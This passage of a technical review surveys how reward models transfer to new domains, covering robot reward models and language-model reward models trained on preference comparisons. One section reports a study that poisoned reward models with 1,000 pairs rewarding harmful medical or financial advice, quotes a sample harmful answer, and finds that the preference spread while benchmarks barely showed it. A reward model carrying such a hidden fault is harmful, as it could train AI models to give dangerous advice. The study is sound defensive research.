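Robometer's network can compare two videos directly, whereas the Bradley–Terry model scores each run separately and compares the totals. With the Bradley–Terry loss, Robometer's ranking correlation on new videos fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

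An agent in training produces one run at a time, so its reward is the predicted progress rather than the outcome of a comparison. The comparison loss affects this reward only indirectly, by changing the network that both predictions share. Another output estimates whether the task is complete.

A program builds the pairs in three ways:

- **Different outcomes.** For the same instruction, a successful run beats a failed one, and a run that got further beats one that got less far.
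- **Different tasks.** The program takes videos of two tasks but shows the network only one of the instructions. The video that matches it wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0 throughout.
- **Rewound videos.** The program plays part of a successful run forwards and then backwards, so that a drawer opens and shuts again. The version without the rewind wins, and the progress targets fall while the video runs backwards.

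Most of these comparisons therefore involve no human judgement of which run is better. The main exception is a set of 12,379 runs, about 1.2% of the total, for which people scored how far a robot got with its task. The program turns these scores into pairs. In another dataset, a vision-language model labelled the outcomes, and the researchers used a second model to discard 45% of the runs because of wrong labels or impossible tasks.

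These pairs train the network to rate success above failure, the requested task above another one, and progress above undoing it. They contain almost no information about which of two successful runs a person would prefer. If one robot sets a cup down gently and another bangs it down, both runs count as successes and no pair ranks one above the other, whereas the people in the study by Torne and colleagues could say that one run was more hygienic. Robometer's results are therefore good evidence that comparisons are a useful training signal for transfer, but weak evidence that learned human preferences transfer. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, cites tests on a real robot in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

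### Ranking runs by new robots

Robometer tests transfer on several hundred new videos recorded at three universities, some showing robots that RBM-1M doesn't contain. The videos for each task include failed, partly successful and successful runs. Kendall's τ between the final scores and the true order of the runs was 0.64 for Robometer and 0.50 for RoboReward, the next-best model. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's training data, so the larger dataset accounts for more of the lead than the method does.

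When Robometer compared two of these videos directly, it chose correctly for 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality and 97.6% of pairs from different tasks. GPT-5 mini, which saw only the last frame of each run, chose correctly for 55.5% and 65.1%.

The researchers also trained versions without comparisons. The table shows Kendall's τ on unseen simulated tasks and on the new videos.

| Training | Unseen simulated tasks | New videos |
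|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Comparisons helped even without recorded failures, because the program can still rewind videos and make pairs from different tasks. Rewinding mattered most. Removing it lowered the correlation on the new videos from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing pairs from different tasks lowered it to 0.56.

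A common check of reward models is whether their scores rise over a successful video. This check would have missed most of this improvement, because on the simulated tasks the correlation between score and time was 0.96 with progress alone and 0.98 with the full method. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time passes the check. They tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the best models ranked complete runs well enough to select good ones. During a run, however, the scores depended more on how much of the run had passed than on the state of the task. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive view.

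Robometer's scores also depend on how the instruction is written. In one example, a robot made coffee in several steps. With a short instruction, the predicted progress stalled and sometimes fell, but with a detailed one it rose steadily.

### Training robots on Robometer's scores

In simulation, better ranking led to faster learning. The researchers trained agents from scratch on two unseen tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The full version of the reward model worked better than the versions without comparisons or failed runs, and agents trained with it needed a quarter to half as much experience as agents with a sparse reward.

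On a real Franka arm, a pretrained policy moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. About 45 minutes of training on Robometer's scores raised this to 85%, while training on RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%. In a longer task, which involved putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each percentage is based on 20 attempts.

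RBM-1M contains many recordings of Franka arms, so these results mainly test new scenes. The evidence of transfer to a new robot comes from the SO-101, a small arm not in the dataset. Policies learned two tasks from a mix of expert and poor recordings, and with Robometer's rewards they succeeded 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative.

In the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues, Robometer barely distinguished successes from attempts that opened the wrong drawer, despite its 97.6% accuracy on pairs of videos from different tasks. A likely reason is that videos of different tasks usually differ in their objects or movements, whereas the wrong drawer is in the same scene and opens in the same way.

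Luo and colleagues also tried the complete training procedure from the Robometer paper, which ends a run and counts it as a success once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In their drawer runs, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes. Training this way raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1. In the bowl task, the Robometer paper reports that the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object. Whether training on the scores makes the robot more or less likely to act on the wrong object seems to depend on the scene.

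### Choosing questions for the new domain

If developers know where they will use a reward, they can ask people for comparisons that are relevant there. Standard methods instead choose the comparison that most reduces uncertainty about all the reward's parameters, including those that make no difference in the new domain.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose the question Q that maximises

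$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q\mid Q,w)\big]}$$

Here w and w′ are two rewards that fit the answers so far, and P(q | Q, w) is the probability of answer q if w is the true reward. The function f measures how well the two rewards agree on behaviour in the new domain. A question therefore gets a high value if the rewards that remain plausible after the answer mostly agree on behaviour there.

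Suppose a person may or may not care about speed, and may or may not care about spills, which gives four equally likely rewards. In the new domain, every robot moves at the same speed, so f is 1 if two rewards agree about spills and 0 otherwise. A question about speed or a question about spills would halve the number of candidates, and a standard method would rate the two questions equally. The formula gives the question about spills a value of 1, because the two remaining rewards agree about spills, and the question about speed a value of 0.5, because the two remaining rewards still disagree about spills.

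Ellis and colleagues tested this on a reward with 15 weighted features. In the original domain, all the features followed a bell curve around 0. In the new one, ten of them were always close to −1 or +1, and the other five stayed the same. Over 50 random sets of weights, rewards learned this way matched the true ones in the new domain better than rewards learned with the standard choice of questions. But the change was fairly mild, because a feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has the same average and spread as before. Unlike speed in the example, none of the 15 features became irrelevant.

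A second test used comparisons of a simulated Sawyer arm feeding a patient to learn a reward for a Jaco arm. A third used comments on a veterinary forum to learn a measure of writing quality, which was then applied to a philosophy forum. The method beat the standard one in both. But a program answered all the questions, and Ellis and colleagues measured agreement between rewards without training any policies on them. They leave extending the method to large neural networks to future work. The method also needs sample behaviour from the new domain.

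### Adapting a reward model with a few comparisons

Another option is to start from an existing reward model and collect a few comparisons for the new task. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, prepare the reward model for this in advance. They note that PEBBLE, a standard method that learns each reward from scratch, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer.

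Their approach uses MAML to train a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. For each task, the program adjusts a copy of the model with a few comparisons and measures its errors on others. It then changes the shared starting weights so that the next adjustment leaves smaller errors. After many rounds, a few comparisons are enough to move the weights towards a new task's reward, if the task resembles the earlier ones. People's answers continue to update the model while the new policy trains.

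*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the policy instead. The agent first practises on many related tasks, so it needs comparisons only to find out which kind of task the person wants. The method chooses questions for the information they provide and allows for wrong answers.

Adapting a reward model can also erase what it learned earlier. Marta, Holk and colleagues (*FLoRA*, 2025) started with a simulated robot that could close a drawer and used 200 synthetic comparisons to teach it to do so from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the reward model gave high scores only in a narrow region on the right. A robot trained on it avoided the left side but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. The new comparisons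 rank the right above the left but don't repeat that a closed drawer is better than an open one, so fine-tuning can overwrite that earlier preference.

FLoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a small correction to each layer. For an input x, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

The matrices A and B are much smaller than W. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights, while A and B together have 8,192 at the setting used in the experiments. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same scores as the original. Training then changes only A and B, which limits how far the reward can move from the original.

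Marta and colleagues tested FLoRA on six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of data. About 10% of the synthetic labels were wrong. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs. "Original" is the reward for the basic task, and "style" is the reward for the new preference. Higher is better for both.

| Task | Comparisons | Original: FLoRA | Original: fine-tuning | Style: FLoRA | Style: fine-tuning |
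|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Closing a drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −4 | −11 |
| Pressing a button | 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Walking | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Walking | 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |

FLoRA preserved more of the original task than fine-tuning in all 12 cases, but it learned the new preference better in only eight. Three of the other four cases used the smaller amount of data, so protecting against forgetting can slow adaptation. Mixing the old comparisons with the new ones, a more obvious way to reduce forgetting, preserved less of the original task than FLoRA in 11 of the 12 cases.

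Restricting the changes matters less with much more data. Robometer adapts its model to 11,000 robot runs, many of them failures. Kendall's τ rose from 0.44 to 0.79 with small corrections like FLoRA's and to 0.80 with fine-tuning of all the weights. The paper does not report whether the adapted models still ranked other videos as well as before.

Marta and colleagues also taught a four-legged robot to stay on one side of the person it was following. It succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts with FLoRA, compared with 10% after ordinary fine-tuning. SURF, a rival method that generates extra training data, reached 75%, but the robot nearly collided with something in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% with FLoRA. A program answered the comparisons here too, although the researchers say it made no difference when they answered them themselves. In all these tests, the robot's task stayed the same and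 only its style changed. Marta and colleagues warn that small corrections may not be enough when a model has to change substantially, as it might for an entirely new task.

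## Transfer between domains in language reward models

Chatbots learn from comparisons in much the same way as simulated robots, but the comparisons are between two responses to the same prompt rather than two clips. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an extra output that gives each whole response a single score. The Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of the two responses instead of two sums of per-step rewards.

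Some problems that arise with games and robots don't arise with language models. Both responses start from the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best response. In control tasks, such a constant could teach an agent to avoid its goal. The dynamics also stay the same in every domain because writing a word adds it to the text, so there is no equivalent of stronger gravity or an unlocked door. Developers who reuse a reward model also normally train a policy that already writes fluently, whereas a new Atari agent starts with random actions.

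Results for single replies therefore test whether a standard of quality learned from some prompts, responses and labellers applies to others, but not whether a reward would still work under new dynamics or with an untrained agent. They also leave out conversations with many turns.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early test of transfer, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used them to judge summaries of news articles. A model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 62.4%, and guessing would give 50%.

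The researchers also took a policy trained to summarise Reddit posts by maximising the learned reward and tested it on news articles without further training. People rated its summaries almost as highly as those of a similar-sized model trained on human-written news summaries, although the policy's summaries were only about half as long. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they beat the human-written summaries once length was taken into account. The human-written summaries are a weak baseline, since the labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary.

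This is good evidence of transfer, but only the source text changed, not the task. Nobody used the Reddit reward model to train a policy on news articles. That would have been a harder test, because training would have pushed the policy towards news summaries that the reward model overrates, and such summaries probably exist. Even on Reddit posts, training a policy too hard against an earlier version of the reward model made the summaries worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The later version still favoured long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

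### Different datasets about the same quality

Datasets meant to capture the same quality can differ much more than this. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on only one dataset and tested them on the other two in its category.

Among the helpfulness datasets, Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3 use human comparisons, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings. The preferred response averages 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. The table shows how often eight-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the original labels picked the preferred response.

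| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The reward models scored an average of 5.2 points lower on a new dataset than models trained on that dataset, across both categories and with a second family of models, Qwen. The average gap was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

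The harmlessness average combines very different results. Llama models trained on the RAIL dataset judged comparisons from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, correctly 96.5% of the time, better than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself (89.3%). Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF reached only 81.2% on RAIL, ten points below those trained on RAIL. PKU-SafeRLHF seems to be easy to judge but poor training data for judging other datasets. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labelling rules, so the study can't show which difference matters most.

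### Students of a weaker model

Le and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the labels come from a weaker model. Developers may need such labels for tasks that people can't judge reliably. A small teacher model learns from the original labels for half of the data and then labels the other half. A larger student model learns only from the teacher's labels. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

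Three measures compare the student with the teacher. The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the training dataset, and the out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost relative to the teacher on the training dataset.

For example, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 72.7% on that dataset and its teacher scored 75.7%, a raw gain of −3.1 points. On UltraFeedback, the student scored 67.6% and the teacher 67.4%, an out-of-distribution gain of 0.2 points. The net transfer score was −2.9.

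To improve transfer, Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR, which keeps the student's internal representation of a response close to that of the original pretrained model. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\big[(h-h_0)^2\big]$$

Here h is the student's last-layer activations on the responses, and h₀ is the corresponding activations in a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The idea is that the pretrained model already represents features that matter in many domains, and training on one dataset can replace them with features that only work there. The penalty worked best when it was weak (λ = 0.0001), which still lets the student learn. All the models already used small corrections like FLoRA's, so limiting the number of trainable weights evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

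The table shows the student's advantage over its teacher on a new dataset, in percentage points, for some of the 24 combinations.

| Student | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 0.2 | 4.7 |
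| Qwen | Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 0.0 | −2.6 |

In the last row, the student did worse with ANCHOR than its much smaller teacher. Weak labels can't fully explain this, because a Qwen model of the student's size trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful (58.4% against 59.4%).

On average, students given ordinary training scored 6.4 points lower on a new dataset than large models trained on that dataset's original labels. Of this gap, 5.2 points remained when the original labels replaced the teacher's, so the teacher's labels accounted for only 1.2 points. ANCHOR reduced that part to 0.2 points, but the larger loss from moving to a new dataset remained.

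Le and colleagues used the Llama reward models to pick the best of four responses on UltraFeedback. ANCHOR raised the share of correct picks from 45.2% to 48.9% for students trained on HelpSteer3, and from 44.2% to 45.2% for those trained on Anthropic Helpful. They did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so the results don't show whether a policy would learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

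### When the preferred style varies

A single dataset usually reflects one idea of a good answer, but people asking about the same thing may want different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to this. The benchmark has 1,097 cases, each with four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that the response fits better than the other three do, then paraphrased that prompt twice. In one case, a terse legal definition of armed robbery is right for someone who needs precision in legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation is right for someone who has to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

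The reward model has to score the suitable response highest of the four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A model that always prefers the same style would also get 25%, since each style is right for a quarter of the prompts.

The 24 reward models tested include some networks more than once, with different scoring methods. The most accurate was Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank the four responses, which chose correctly 49.27% of the time. The best model trained to output scores, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose correctly 49.16% of the time. It was also far more stable, keeping the same ranking across all three phrasings of a prompt in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

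The reward models' scores therefore depended partly on what the prompt asked for, but the models failed about half the time. Both leading models did best on chat, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did worst on reasoning (42%) and Qwen3-235B on writing (43%). The reasoning cases cover mathematics and code, and all four responses in each had passed a correctness check, so a low score there doesn't mean that a reward model misses wrong answers. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the right choice in each case was set by design rather than taken from recorded human preferences.

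Zhou and Li tested only rankings and trained no policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, compares reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of policies trained on those models. It reports that the two match much more closely than they do for other benchmarks.

### A harmful preference that spreads

Transfer can also be harmful, because a reward model can carry a fault into new domains. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice in one domain. They used 1,000 synthetic pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, and labelled the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. In one pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The answer labelled as better says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, while the other says a medical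 professional should see the child that day.

They trained two models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a Llama model from the same series. Before this training, the Llama model never preferred the harmful answer in test pairs from eight domains of advice. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven domains. When it was trained on financial advice instead, the figure was 97.3%. The Qwen model changed in much the same way.

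The preference spread only partly to general questions, such as what to do when bored. On these questions, the share of pairs in which the Llama model preferred the harmful answer rose from 0.5% to 16.9% after medical training and to 36.9% after financial training. The share varied widely by question. After financial training, it was 90% for a question about a husband but only 3% for one about historical figures.

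The seven advice domains are more similar to each other than the datasets of Le and colleagues are. The same procedure generated all the prompts, and the harm was always plausible but bad advice. This similarity probably made transfer easier and may explain why general questions were less affected.

Puri and Prakash also looked at how the change happens inside the network. The score depends on the angle between a fixed direction and the vector that represents the response. In the original Llama model, the vectors for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart. Training on harmful advice reduced this to about 3.5°, and a shift of the harmful vectors towards the fixed direction then gave the harmful answers the higher score.

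A control model trained to prefer politer medical answers showed almost the same narrowing, to about 4°, but it still preferred sound advice in 90.5% of pairs. Narrow training therefore weakens the distinction between good and bad advice even when the training content is harmless. The researchers have not shown that the narrowing is necessary for the reversal.

The fault would have been hard to detect with a standard test. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that covers facts, mathematics, safety and other areas, the faulty Llama models scored 79.0% and 78.5%, down from 83.8% before but still slightly above the unmodified Qwen model. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the faulty rewards, so it is plausible but unproven that a chatbot trained on them would give harmful advice.

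### Judges that write critiques

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they judge. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that ordinary reward models tend to overfit and do worse on unfamiliar data, and that adding learned reasoning helps. Its model was 82.8% accurate on RM-Bench, a benchmark outside its training data.

Reasoning doesn't stop one domain from interfering with another, though. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Training on mathematics alone raised average accuracy on code from 62.9% to 68.6%, but lowered it on safety from 59.9% to 56.3%. Checking a proof resembles checking a program, whereas a safety judgement depends on what the user intends. Adding safety data to the mathematics and code data raised safety accuracy to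 75.2%, but lowered mathematics accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%.

RM-OPD reduces this conflict by training a separate specialist judge for each domain. A single student model then writes its own critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. The student reached 86.0% on mathematics, 73.9% on code and 78.6% on safety.

The results were mixed outside those three domains. The table compares the student with the untrained model and with a judge trained conventionally on the mixed data.

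| Test | Untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, two responses | 59.4% | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| Creative writing, best of several | – | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Professional writing, best of several | – | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Creative writing, two responses | – | 67.7% | 65.0% |

On creative writing, the student was better than the other judge at picking the best of several responses but worse at picking the better of two, so the direction of the effect depends on the test. On chat, the improvement over the untrained model was under two points. Su and colleagues measured only how well the judges choose and did not train a chatbot on their choices.

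### From rankings to trained policies

A reward model that ranks well can still produce a poor policy, as the robot experiments showed. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter language model with each of two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, but the average score on those tests collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

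How useful a ranking test is depends on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* found that its scores are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. A high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results when training a policy, which also depended on the details of the training. The paper therefore advises developers to repeat the winning model's training recipe in their own set-up instead of just downloading the model.

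One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes barely affect training or even help it, while others harm it. Weighting mistakes by the harm they would do to training usually made benchmark scores correlate better with the trained models' performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.
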